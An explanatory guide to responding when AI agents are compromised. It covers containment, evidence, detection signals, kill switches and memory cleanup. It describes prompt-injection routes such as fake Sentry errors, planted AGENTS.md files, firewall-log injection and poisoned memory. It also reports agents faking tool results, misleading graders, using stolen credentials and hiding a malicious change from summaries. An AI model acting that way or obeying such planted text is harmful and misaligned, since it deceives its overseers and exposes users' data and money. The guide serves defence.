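At 02:40 the shop's incident is critical because the agent can still send emails without approval. The level drops to serious once the analyst has suspended the agent and confirmed that its old tokens fail, and it stays there because nobody can recall the email with the 40 addresses. The analyst should record both levels with their times, since reporting deadlines may depend on when staff understood what had happened.

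On 27 June, OpenAI's agents were reaching other systems without approval. This is critical whether or not anyone meant harm, because the table doesn't include motive.

A severity scale only helps if someone sees the alert. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder moved through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

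### Copy first or cut off first

CoSAI advises responders to make forensic copies before containment. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, puts containment first. Responders revoke the agent's credentials, block its outbound traffic and freeze its queues of pending work, then take a snapshot of the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also favours cutting the agent off, because revoking credentials and blocking outbound traffic can stop an attack before anyone fully understands it.

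Much of this disagreement arises because the sources use "containment" to mean different things. For a model with memory, CoSAI's containment steps include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, which would destroy evidence that investigators need. Cancelling a token at the identity provider leaves the memory and history intact. In most cases, responders should therefore cut off the agent's access from outside, copy the data it holds, and only then change anything inside it.

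Copying the evidence before cutting off the agent makes sense when the agent can't do further harm in the meantime, for example because it is waiting for a person's approval. It may also be necessary if a vendor hosts the agent and deletes its sessions when a customer disables the account. The export should also come first if it takes a minute and the agent can only read public documents. The shop's agent can issue refunds and send emails, so the analyst should cut it off first, even if some evidence is lost.

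Leaving an agent connected can also lead to the loss of evidence. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 UTC about a separate attack by its agents on its own systems, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a password and key store, and one created an administrator account. OpenAI's timeline also shows that workloads and storage volumes created by agents were deleted 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs. Nothing in its account suggests that staff waited to collect evidence, but a responder who did could lose it in the same way.

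While Hugging Face was stopping the intrusion, it also retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. It matched these with its own platform logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to the timeline that Schneier on Security quotes. The analysis showed that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the test.

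Preserved files also helped connect the two companies' investigations. The agents had stored material in another organisation's online account, and OpenAI arranged to preserve the files and remove them from public view. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials in the files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident.

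### Suspending an agent without losing its context

The model itself usually keeps nothing between requests. The context is in the host, and much of it may disappear when the session closes:

- the full prompt as the host last assembled it, including results that no log recorded
- the tool descriptions that each server presented in that session
- running programs, open network connections and temporary files in the sandbox
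- tool calls that were waiting for approval or for their turn in a queue

Even METR, with OpenAI's cooperation, had to work around such gaps. Container resets had wiped recent activity from many transcripts, and individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. At least 7% of the transcripts contained false tool results, because agents had found a way to show one command in the record while running another. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but staff should still check an agent's transcript against the business systems' logs.

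For an agent that runs on the organisation's own servers, a safe order is:

1. Disable its tokens and block its outbound traffic, except to the evidence store. Disabling an account is better than deleting it, because deletion may remove its history.
2. Freeze queues and scheduled tasks so that no pending action runs later.
3. Turn off automatic restarts, then pause the program without closing it. A paused container keeps its working memory, but a hosting platform that gets no response from it may replace it with a new one.
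4. Save the working memory as well as the disk. An ordinary disk snapshot omits anything that existed only in memory.
5. Export the conversation, instructions, tool descriptions and pending calls. Record a hash of every copy, along with who made it and when.

If the agent runs on an employee's laptop, the employee should disconnect the laptop from the network but leave it switched on. If a vendor hosts the agent, the shop should ask the vendor to provide an export and immediately stop routine deletion.

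Staff shouldn't ask the agent to explain what it did. Each question adds text to the context, and in a long session it may cause the host to replace older messages with a summary. Reopening the session on the same machine is also risky. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes Mini Shai-Hulud, malware from May 2026 that added a startup command to a coding agent's settings. Opening a new session ran the malware again before the user had typed anything. Investigators should therefore work on a copy, on a computer with no network access.

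### Using AI to investigate

A busy agent can produce more records than a person can read in a week. Hugging Face first detected its break-in with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts, several of which turned out to be connected. Staff then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions to build a timeline and list the stolen credentials, which took hours instead of the usual days.

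Their first attempt failed because the safety filters on commercial models blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. METR ran into similar filters and needed OpenAI to lift them. An organisation should therefore choose a model for this work in advance and test it on realistic attack material during an exercise.

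*SecRespond*, a benchmark published in July by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), is the best available measurement of how well AI agents respond to incidents. They attacked ten cloud computers running Linux or Windows, using methods such as guessing passwords and planting a malicious software package, and then took a snapshot of each disk. An AI agent received the snapshot along with alerts and scan results from a security product. It had to reconstruct the intrusion, report weaknesses in the machine and write a repair plan. Three language models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints designed by security experts.

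The researchers tested 23 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4% averaged over detection and planning, and no model found every problem and planned all the repairs on even one machine. Agents followed up alerts well but often missed problems that had not triggered one. They averaged 75.4% at detecting direct signs of the intrusion, such as malicious files and processes, but 58.8% at detecting the mechanisms an attacker leaves to get back in. Every model scored lower on planning repairs than on detection, and GPT-5.5 scored 34.7 percentage points lower. Agents tended to suggest the obvious first fix and leave out the rest.

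Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what AI agents can do now. The benchmark also covers only ordinary intrusions, with no prompts, tool calls or agent memory to examine. The results support the shop using an AI assistant to assemble a timeline, but not to declare a system clean.

METR's experience is closer to the shop's problem, since its investigators used AI agents to read other agents' transcripts. They spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits over six working days and received well over a thousand pages of analysis. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents tended to adopt the reviewed agent's point of view. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't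 make clear that this was deceptive. METR still judged that the investigation would have been impossible without AI in the time available.

Nobody caused those errors on purpose, but an attacker can also plant text in the evidence. The shop's analyst may be about to give an AI assistant the ticket that misled the support agent, and that ticket might contain a hidden instruction for any AI reader to describe the email as routine. CoSAI suggests running AI forensic tools in isolated environments to guard against this, though it gives no test results. The risk is realistic, because in the July incident OpenAI found that its agents had sometimes tried to hide their cheating by printing text meant to mislead the automated grader.

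An AI assistant that reads the evidence should have no network access, no credentials and no tools beyond reading a copy of the files. It should cite a record for every claim, so that a simple program can check that the record exists and contains the quoted words. This check catches invented records and quotations but not omissions, so a person should read everything the agent under investigation received just before its first wrong tool call. Staff can also test for omissions by adding a harmless instruction to a copy of the log that tells the assistant to leave out a particular record, then checking whether its report omits that record.

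## Detecting and stopping an abused agent

The furniture shop learned about the 40 leaked addresses because its mail monitoring flagged an unfamiliar recipient. If the planted instruction had been to issue £50 refunds on real orders, there would have been no unfamiliar recipient to flag, and the shop might have found out only when someone checked the accounts. Staff therefore need several ways to spot actions that don't fit the task, and a way to stop the agent quickly enough to limit the damage.

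### Five signals and how to compute them

Ordinary software can compute all five signals from the session identifier, the tool calls and their arguments.

| Signal | How to compute it | What it misses | Common false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new tool sequence | List every run of three tool calls from the past 90 days and flag any run not on the list | Abuse that follows the normal sequence, such as a false refund | A new tool, a new model version, a rare but genuine request |
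| A new destination | Compare each recipient, web domain or account with those the task involves | Data sent to a permitted destination that the attacker can read | A customer who writes from a second address |
| Arguments larger than the task needs | Count the records or people in each outgoing call and compare the count with the usual maximum | A slow leak of one record at a time | A customer who asks for a full order history |
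| A sensitive read, then an outbound write | Label each tool as reading private data, sending data out, or both, and flag the combination within a session | Data that the agent saves to memory and sends in a later session | Nearly every normal support ticket |
| Repeated denials | Count refused calls per session, for example five in ten minutes | Abuse that needs no extra permission | An expired token or a system outage |

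The shop's agent has six tools (read a ticket, reply, look up an order, refund, change an address, search policies), which makes 216 possible sequences of three calls. If normal work has used 50 of them, the software flags the first appearance of any of the other 166. This works badly for the first few days after a model upgrade, because the new model may handle the same ticket with a different sequence. It also fails if an attack was already under way during the 90 days the software learned from, because the software will treat the attacker's sequence as normal.

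The other signals need adapting to the job. A list of past recipients is useless to a shop that writes to new customers every day, so the software should compare each recipient with the person who opened the ticket. Message length is also a poor signal, because forty names and addresses take up about 3,000 characters, no more than a long reply about the returns policy. It is better to count the customers mentioned, since a reply that mentions 40 is almost certainly wrong. The agent looks up an order before most replies, so a rule that flags "a sensitive read, then an outbound write" would flag its normal work. A better rule flags a reply only if it contains a name, address or order number belonging to somebody other than the recipient, although an attacker can evade this check by having the agent encode the data.

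The pattern of an agent's denied requests is more informative than their number. An agent that makes the same refused call 30 times probably has an expired token. One that tries five different tools and is refused each time may be looking for a way round a restriction, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. The records of refused requests also need careful handling, because attackers can use them to reach an agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes an attack demonstrated by Tenet Security, an AI agent security company. The attacker sends a request that the firewall blocks and records, and an agent later reads the record, so the company's own security controls deliver the attack.

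At 2,000 tickets a day, a signal that wrongly flags 1% of them produces 20 false alarms a day, or 1,800 over three months in which there may have been one real attack, and analysts will stop reading them. If two signals each have a 1% false alarm rate and are independent, both will wrongly flag the same ticket once in 10,000 tickets, or about once every five days. They won't be fully independent, since an unusual but legitimate request can set off several signals at once, but the combination is still much more useful than either alone. The shop might record a new tool sequence without alerting anyone, and wake the analyst when a ticket combines a new destination with data from several customers.

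None of the five would catch the false refund, because the agent takes the same steps as for a genuine refund: it reads a ticket, looks up the order, refunds £50 and replies to the person who wrote in. To detect false refunds, the shop needs a business measure, such as the share of tickets that end in a refund, and it will notice only after several have gone through.

A second AI model can look for subtler problems by reading the whole session. OpenAI has built a monitor that examines the full series of actions for signs that a model is bypassing a limit set by the user. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work after a false alarm. This takes more computing power than counting. OpenAI's internal system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.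 A second model shouldn't replace the simple counts, because the attacker's text can mislead it too.

### The Sentry attack: no server breached and no credential stolen

Developers use Sentry to collect error reports from their websites and apps. A website's code includes a public key, called a DSN, that lets a visitor's browser send reports. The key can only submit data, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish.

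Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) shows how an attacker could use that key to send Sentry a fake error. The error's text includes a "Resolution" that looks like Sentry's advice. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetches the fake one through Sentry's MCP server, takes the resolution as guidance and runs the command in it. The command installs a software package that the attacker controls. The package runs with the developer's permissions, which can expose cloud keys, code repository tokens and the addresses of private repositories to the attacker.

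The attacker needs no password and doesn't break into any system. Sentry's server returns the data it holds, its tool descriptions are accurate, and the request comes from a real employee. An investigator who checked for a stolen token, a misused account or a changed tool description would find nothing, and would discover the cause only by reading the error report that the agent had read.

In Tenet's controlled tests, more than 100 agents acted on the injected errors. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a success rate of 85% across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with keys that would accept a fake error. This count is a weaker measure of the danger, because the keys are public by design and an organisation is at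 risk only if one of its agents reads Sentry's reports and can run commands.

Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry agreed that the weakness existed but refused to remove the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and instead began filtering out one string. No public statement from Sentry has turned up, so this rests on Tenet's account. Sentry's position has some merit, because an error report can contain whatever text an application was handling when it crashed, and Sentry can't reliably tell whether a crash really happened. But the filter won't help much, since an attacker can reword the text.

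Most of the five signals do badly here:

- The tool sequence is normal, because coding agents often read an error and then install a package.
- The install command is short.
- There are no denials, because the developer's account may do all of this.
- The sensitive read and the outbound write both happen inside the package, after the agent has started it, so the agent's log shows a single command.

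Suppose an agent installs a package that nobody in the organization has used before, and the package then contacts an unfamiliar server. The connection to that server is the useful warning sign, provided that staff monitor network traffic as well as the agent's log.

Tenet's recommended settings suggest that the attack can be caught outside the agent's runtime, although Tenet, which sells runtime protection, concludes that the runtime is the only place left to catch it. The news site Forkast reports that the main control in these settings is a network rule that blocks all outbound connections except those on an approved list. Other settings require approval before any command runs and stop programs that the agent starts from reading folders where developers keep keys. The network rule's protection depends on what the list allows. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the command in the demonstration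 fetched a package from npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. An organisation that approves the whole registry will let the package in, and has to rely on the rule to stop the stolen keys from leaving. An internal copy of the registry that holds only reviewed packages keeps unreviewed ones out, but developers have to wait for new packages.

Anyone can open a support ticket with the furniture shop, so its ticket form lets strangers put text in front of the agent, just as the public key does.

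### Containment from narrowest to widest

Responders have eight ways to contain an abused agent, and each leaves something running. Containment often misses sub-agents, which the first agent launches to handle part of a task and which may have their own sessions and tokens.

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves running | Cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Require approval | Refunds, replies and address changes that nobody has checked | Reading, work already approved, and sub-agents outside the rule | Staff time for every action |
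| 2. Make tools read-only | All changes through those tools | Reading, leaks through search queries, and queued changes | The agent can draft replies but not send them |
| 3. Disable one tool | One kind of action | All other tools, including any that can achieve the same result | One function, such as refunds |
| 4. Suspend the session | The next step in that conversation | Other sessions that read the same text, sub-agents, queued work and issued tokens | One customer waits |
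| 5. Revoke the agent's identity | New logins and token renewals | Tokens that remain valid until they expire, credentials held by MCP servers, and sub-agents with their own identities | All tickets wait, as does any other workflow that shares the account |
| 6. Block outbound traffic | Data leaving the agent's machine, and requests to an outside model | Damage inside the network, and messages that the helpdesk vendor has already accepted | The agent loses its model and every outside tool |
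| 7. Freeze queues and scheduled jobs | Refunds, emails and tasks that haven't started | Sessions and sub-agents already at work | Genuine refunds and emails wait too |
| 8. Stop all agents of that kind | Every copy that may have read the same text | Issued tokens, queued work, and programs or other kinds of agent that they started | No automated support |

A wider step doesn't necessarily include the narrower ones. Stopping every support agent at 3am won't prevent 30 refunds that the agent has already scheduled for 6am, because the payment system will issue them without the agent.

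Issued tokens cause a similar problem. Many business systems accept an access token by checking its signature and expiry date, without asking the identity provider whether it is still valid. Revoking the agent's identity then prevents renewal, but a thief who copied the token can use it until it expires. That could cost the shop £3,000 with a one-hour token and a limit of 60 refunds an hour, or about £250 with a five-minute token and refunds spaced a minute apart. The shop can also block the agent's account in the orders server itself, which takes effect immediately.

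Requiring human approval takes a lot of staff time. Checking 2,000 replies a day at 30 seconds each takes almost 17 hours. Checking only refunds takes at most 30 minutes of every hour, which one person can manage for a night. Approval also helps only if the reviewer sees enough to recognise the problem. In the Sentry attack, a developer asked to approve the command would have seen what looked like Sentry's recommended fix.

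At 02:40, the analyst doesn't know where the instruction came from. Suspending one session would be enough if the instruction was in one ticket, but if it was in a policy document, every other session could read it too. The analyst should therefore stop all the support agents, revoke their identity, block their outbound traffic and freeze the queues, in an order that preserves the evidence. At the shop's average rate, each hour without the agent delays about 83 tickets, which is much less harmful than the £3,000 in refunds the agent could pay out in that hour.

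The shop can then restore the agent's permissions in stages. Once staff have traced the instruction to a ticket and removed it, they might let the agent draft replies, then send them to the person who opened the ticket, and only later issue refunds. Narrow steps make sense as a first response when staff can already tell from the log what the cause was and that it affected only one session or one tool.

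### How many actions get through

To find how many tool calls an agent makes before it stops, multiply its call rate by the delay in stopping it. A rate of 20 tool calls a minute is realistic for the shop, whose agents average about 14 model calls a minute over a day.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), stopping a research job's model output takes at most 35 seconds after the order. At 20 calls a minute, about 12 more calls would go through in that time. If the analyst first spends 30 minutes getting approval from a manager and a director, 600 calls go through before the order is given.

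| Delay | Tool calls | Loss if the agent makes one £50 refund a minute | Addresses leaked if every second call sends one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 12 | £50 at most | 6 |
| 5 minutes | 100 | £250 | 50 |
| 30 minutes | 600 | £1,500 | 300 |
| 5 hours 34 minutes | 6,680 | £16,700 | 3,340 |

The last delay is the time from OpenAI's alert on 19 July until responders began stopping the test runs. OpenAI's agents weren't issuing refunds, but the figures show what such a delay would cost a business like the shop.

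The figures in the refund column are based on the orders server spacing refunds a minute apart. If it only enforces a total of 60 an hour, an agent making 20 calls a minute can use up all 60 in three minutes, and the shop still loses £600 if the agent is halted at 35 seconds. Replies have no limit. The shop sends fewer than two a minute on average, so a limit of three a minute would rarely affect normal use, and it would cut the number of addresses leaked in 30 minutes from 300 to 90.

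OpenAI's 35 seconds start only after a person or software has decided to stop the job. The Next Web reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert took that long and staff spent another 30 minutes judging it, 1,212 calls would go through, only 12 of them during the halt itself. *SoK* lists time-to-contain among the measures that staff can compute from an agent's records. Splitting that measure into time to detect, time to decide and time to halt is useful because a faster halt helps very little when the delay is in the approval chain.

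OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that carries out the halt, and a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps. A monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room fails, jobs can't get model output until service returns.

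The agent can't ignore this kind of stop, because it never receives the model's next answer. But any tool call the model has already issued will still run, and so will any program the agent has started. Control Room also covers OpenAI's own research jobs, so customers can't count on the company to halt their agents in 35 seconds. The shop could build a simple version by having the gateway that carries its prompts check an on/off setting before forwarding each request. It would have to decide whether a fault in the gateway should stop the support desk, which it should if the agent can send money at night.

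Even an instant halt can't undo an agent's first harmful action. The shop's agent leaked 40 addresses in one email, and a coding agent can do damage with one bad command. For actions that staff can't reverse, a built-in delay protects better than a fast stop. The helpdesk can hold every email to a new recipient for five minutes, which customers will hardly notice, and the analyst can use that time to spot a bad one and freeze the queue.

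### AIR: an agent that responds to its own incidents

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, tried to remove the wait for a person altogether. AIR (Agent Incident Response) adds detection, containment, recovery and prevention to the agent's own loop. Developers write rules in three parts. The trigger names a tool, the check describes in ordinary language what would count as an incident, and the remedy tells the agent what to do about it. A rule for the shop might read:

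```
rule @other_customers_data
trigger reply_to_customer
check
  the reply contains personal data about anyone
  except the person who opened the ticket
remediate
  send no more replies, suspend the session
  and alert the analyst
end
```

After each tool call, AIR selects the rules whose trigger matches that tool. The agent then inspects its environment and recent history to decide whether each rule's check is true. If it is, the agent carries out the rule's remedy and abandons its original task. It then writes a guardrail rule describing the kind of plan that led to the incident. In later tasks, AIR compares each new plan with these guardrail rules and blocks any plan that matches before the agent acts.

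The researchers tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all running OpenAI's GPT-5: one that writes and runs code, one that does chores in a simulated home, and one that uses a web browser. They gave the agents 1,210 risky tasks from existing benchmarks, wrote the response rules by hand from the benchmarks' risk categories, and judged the outcomes themselves. Many tasks caused no incident because the agent refused or couldn't do them. The results for the remaining tasks are below.

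| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | New rule prevents a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 that allowed repair | 535 |
| Household | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

These are high success rates, but repair was possible for only 122 of the 567 coding incidents. The others included cases where an agent read secret files and posted them online, which no later action can reverse. AIR caught 19 of 30 incidents in one category of coding error and 22 of 30 in another. Xiao and colleagues attribute these low counts to agents that never produced the intended flaw, yet their method was supposed to exclude such tasks from the incident count.

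AIR raised no false alarms in 50 safe household tasks or 35 safe browser tasks. The browser result is weak evidence because the agent completed only eight of those tasks, and the researchers report no such test for the coding agent. Even if all 85 tasks are counted, the results are consistent with a true false alarm rate of up to about 3.5%, which would mean 70 false alarms a day at the shop.

The checks also slow the agent down. Safe household tasks took 44% longer on average (39.6 seconds instead of 27.4), and safe browser tasks 40% longer. The agent took 7 to 12 seconds to recognise an incident and another 11 to 26 seconds to respond, depending on the type of agent. Including detection, that is about as fast as OpenAI's halt.

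Two further experiments tested the parts separately. When the researchers removed the written remedies and left the agent to work out its own repair, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% for the household agent and from 98% to 77% for the browser agent. This is good evidence for writing containment steps in advance, whoever carries them out. To test the guardrail rules, the researchers ran a sample of tasks three times. The coding agent's incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to 0, and the household agent's from 67 to 5 and then to 2. Because the tasks were the same each time, the results show that AIR prevents repeats but are weaker evidence of how it handles new attacks.

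The main objection to AIR is that it relies on a deceived agent to recognise the deception and repair the damage. In the Sentry attack, the agent believed the command came from Sentry. If an AIR rule then required it to check whether it had installed an untrusted package, it might well conclude that it had followed the official advice. Xiao and colleagues accept that AIR depends on the agent's reasoning, and suggest that the agent pass cases to a person when its confidence is low, but a deceived agent may be entirely confident.

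In browser tasks that used misleading text on web pages, AIR detected 11 of the 12 incidents the text caused. An agent that has been fooled into an action can therefore still recognise the problem when asked a specific question about it. However, the tests don't include an attacker who knows about the check and writes text to defeat it, for example by claiming that the security team has already approved the package.

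The remedies and the new rules also carry risks. One of AIR's example rules tells the agent to delete a phishing email after closing it. At the shop, a similar rule could delete the ticket with the planted instruction before anyone had copied it. The agent also writes guardrail rules just after reading the attacker's text, and they remain in force after the session ends. An attacker might use this to create a rule that blocks all refunds, or one too narrow to ever apply, so a person should approve each rule before it takes effect.

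AIR's rule format is still useful without giving the agent this much responsibility. The shop could keep the triggers and have ordinary software do the checks that need no judgement, such as comparing the customers named in a reply with the person who opened the ticket. A separate model with no tools could do the remaining checks. The remedy would be a tested command, run from an account the agent can't use, that suspends the session and holds its outgoing messages.

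## Cleaning an agent's memory and undoing its actions

If the analyst traces the furniture shop's leaked addresses to a line hidden in a support ticket, deletes the ticket and restarts the agent, the leak could still happen again. The agent may already have copied the line into its notes on returning customers, and the host builds each session from stored files that include those notes. A replacement model would receive them too. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* makes a similar point about a hypothetical attack by email. Removing the email doesn't clear what the agent saved to memory, and any malicious skill (a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task) remains even if the model is replaced.

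Updating the software may not remove an attacker's changes either. On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension could be downloaded for about 11 hours from the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. Cursor estimates that it reached at most 5,000 users. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), the extension tried to add an attacker's login key to the computer, along with settings that kept retrying a connection to the attacker. Installing the clean version left those settings in place.

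### What to compare with a known good copy

Responders need to check everything that outlasts a session, ideally against copies made before the incident.

| Persistent state | What to compare it with | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Memory store | A snapshot from before the first hostile text | Notes that tell the agent to do something, or that contain unfamiliar addresses |
| Summaries | The records they condense | Statements that no record supports |
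| Search index | The documents it was built from | Entries whose document has changed or no longer exists |
| Instruction files | The reviewed version | Files that nobody on the staff wrote |
| Skills and plugins | The reviewed version, by hash | Extra files, or an update that nobody approved |
| Hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments | The reviewed version | Commands that run when a session starts or a folder opens |
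| Tool settings | An export of the approved settings | New MCP servers, a changed model address, approvals switched off |
| Scheduled tasks and login keys | The inventory | Anything created during the incident |

The publisher's current version isn't always safe to compare against. The tampered extension appeared under Anthropic's verified account on Cursor's marketplace, so a copy installed that day would have matched the published version. Staff should compare the installed copy with a version they reviewed earlier and stored where the agent can't change it.

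Reopening an agent session can rerun planted malware, as with Mini Shai-Hulud, and so can opening a project folder in a code editor. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file that causes an attacker's code to be downloaded after someone opens the project folder and the editor reads the file. CoderLegion's *I handed Claude Code the keys* describes hooks that stay on the disk after a developer removes the infected package and clears the package cache. Responders should therefore read settings and hook files in a plain text viewer before anyone opens the folder in an editor or an agent.

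### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

Many coding agents read a file called AGENTS.md in the folder where they start, and follow its instructions as they would the user's. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes one found in a customer's Downloads folder. It looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but near the end it contained an instruction for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to install a malicious software package. Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, blocked the installation before any code ran. Nobody knows how the file got there. The researchers showed that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, although most browsers show a notification.

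The researchers then ran the file on an isolated virtual machine, and Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). The 90% therefore measures how often Codex followed the file's instructions, not how often the malware would have worked.

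For a responder, the change to Codex's settings matters most. The instruction file had Codex register an MCP server in the settings for the whole computer, so Codex would start that server in every later session, in any folder. The server's start command installed the malicious package. Deleting the instruction file would have left the server registered, and if a responder had deleted only the package, the next session would have reinstalled it. npm, the registry that hosted the package, has since removed it.

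The researchers also wrote a similar file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In about half of the tests, it changed a setting so that requests to the model, along with the user's login token, went to the researchers' server. Staff who find such a change should correct the address before they issue a new token, or the new token will go to the attacker too.

On a computer that may have read a planted file, responders should look for:

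- AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md files that nobody on the staff wrote, starting with the Downloads and home folders
- unfamiliar MCP servers in Codex's settings file, `~/.codex/config.toml`
- an unexpected `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` in Claude Code's settings, both for the project and for the user
- commands that started an agent with its approval prompts and sandbox switched off
- the package `function-color`, which Forever Security treats as proof that the whole computer is compromised

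The search has to include the folders above the agent's starting folder. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that Claude Code reads an AGENTS.md in any of those folders that lacks a CLAUDE.md.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly responded to the research by 2 November. Both companies advise users to start agents in a project's own folder, according to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026). Forever Security argues that the companies have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. That is a fair point about reading the file, but vendors could still require a person's approval before an agent edits its own settings. Claude Code normally asks for this approval, which KIberblick says stopped the attack in half of the tests.

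In April 2026, NVIDIA showed that a compromised software library could detect OpenAI's Codex and write its own AGENTS.md, an instruction file that told Codex to slow down the program it was writing and leave this out of its summaries. OpenAI concluded that the risk was not significantly greater than that of any compromised library, according to daily.dev's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. That may be right about the break-in, since a malicious library can already do a lot of damage, but the cleanup is harder. Staff have to delete both the library and the file, because the library can write the file again at the next build, and the file remains after the library is gone. They also have to read the code that Codex wrote in the meantime, because its summaries would leave out the change.

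### How one entry spreads

In the furniture shop example, suppose the agent reads the hostile ticket and saves a note to copy address queries to an outside "archive". That night, a scheduled job condenses the day's notes into a list of lessons, including "copy address queries to the archive". This wording no longer matches the ticket, so a search for the attacker's text may miss it. Every new session loads the lessons, and a second agent, which handles returns, copies them into its own memory.

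In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) survey research on agents that update their own memory, tools or working rules from experience. They argue that the same text can be harmless in one conversation, unsafe as a lasting memory and critical once it becomes a rule. This can happen without an attacker. If the shop once accepts a late return as a favour, the agent might save this as "late returns are accepted" and apply it to everyone.

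The survey distinguishes between stopping an event, repairing its cause, and repairing the cause's descendants, meaning everything derived from it. In the shop's case, a mail filter that blocks the next leak stops an event. Deleting the original note repairs the entry, but the lessons and the returns agent's memory can still cause another leak. Counting blocked emails doesn't show which of these repairs have been made. A repair has to cover every place where the instruction could become active again, because an attacker needs only one working route.

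Staff find the poisoned note's descendants by listing every session that read the note and every entry those sessions wrote. They repeat this for each new entry until the list stops growing. The log of full prompts shows what each session read, for as long as the shop keeps the log.

An infection can keep spreading between two kinds of agent even when it would die out in either kind alone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives an example with invented rates. An infected agent infects fewer than one other of its own kind on average, but once the two kinds can also infect each other, each round of infections is about 9% larger than the last. In this example, isolating the agents and limiting what they can store cuts each round to 38% of the previous one. The shop should therefore clean both agents before it reconnects either to a shared memory, since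 a clean agent could pick up the instruction from the other.

### Selective deletion or rollback

CoSAI's playbook for memory injection starts with software that checks new memory entries for signs of tampering. If an entry looks suspicious, responders isolate the session and suspend access to the poisoned part of the memory. Analysts receive a snapshot of the memory and the logs, and compare the suspicious entries with earlier, harmless ones. They delete or relabel the bad entries, and retrain or reset the agent if the attack affected its planning. The last step is to log the incident. The playbook has no step for finding entries derived from the bad ones or for testing the agent before it returns to service, although the framework's general advice includes validation before redeployment.

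Staff should move a suspect entry from the agent's memory to the evidence store rather than just label it "untrusted", because the model may still read and follow the labelled entry.

Many agents search documents through a vector index, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. One step in CoSAI's playbook for poisoned document tags is to remove the suspicious item from the index, have a person correct its tags and then rebuild the index from the validated items. This step also applies to other search indexes. If staff correct only the source document, the index may keep returning the old version.

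The main alternative to deleting entries is rolling the whole memory back to a snapshot. In an invented example, the shop's agent writes 200 notes a day and read the hostile ticket 21 days ago. Fifteen sessions read the poisoned note and wrote nine more notes, which no other session has read.

| Repair | Notes lost | What the shop can be sure of |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the poisoned note | 1 | The agent can't read that note again, but nine possible copies remain |
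| Delete it and everything derived from it | 10 | The memory is clean if the log of what each session read is complete |
| Roll back to a snapshot from before the ticket | 4,200 | The memory is clean if the ticket was the first hostile text |
| Roll back, then recreate the notes from reviewed tickets | Few, but at a cost in staff time | The same as for a rollback, if the review catches every hostile ticket |

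Deleting ten notes is clearly better here if the log is complete. But if the nightly job had put the instruction into the lessons, about 2,000 sessions a day would have loaded it, and nearly every note written since would count as derived from it. Tracing would then delete almost as much as a rollback and take much longer. A reasonable rule is to delete selectively while the poisoned text has reached only a few sessions, and to roll back once it is in something that every session loads.

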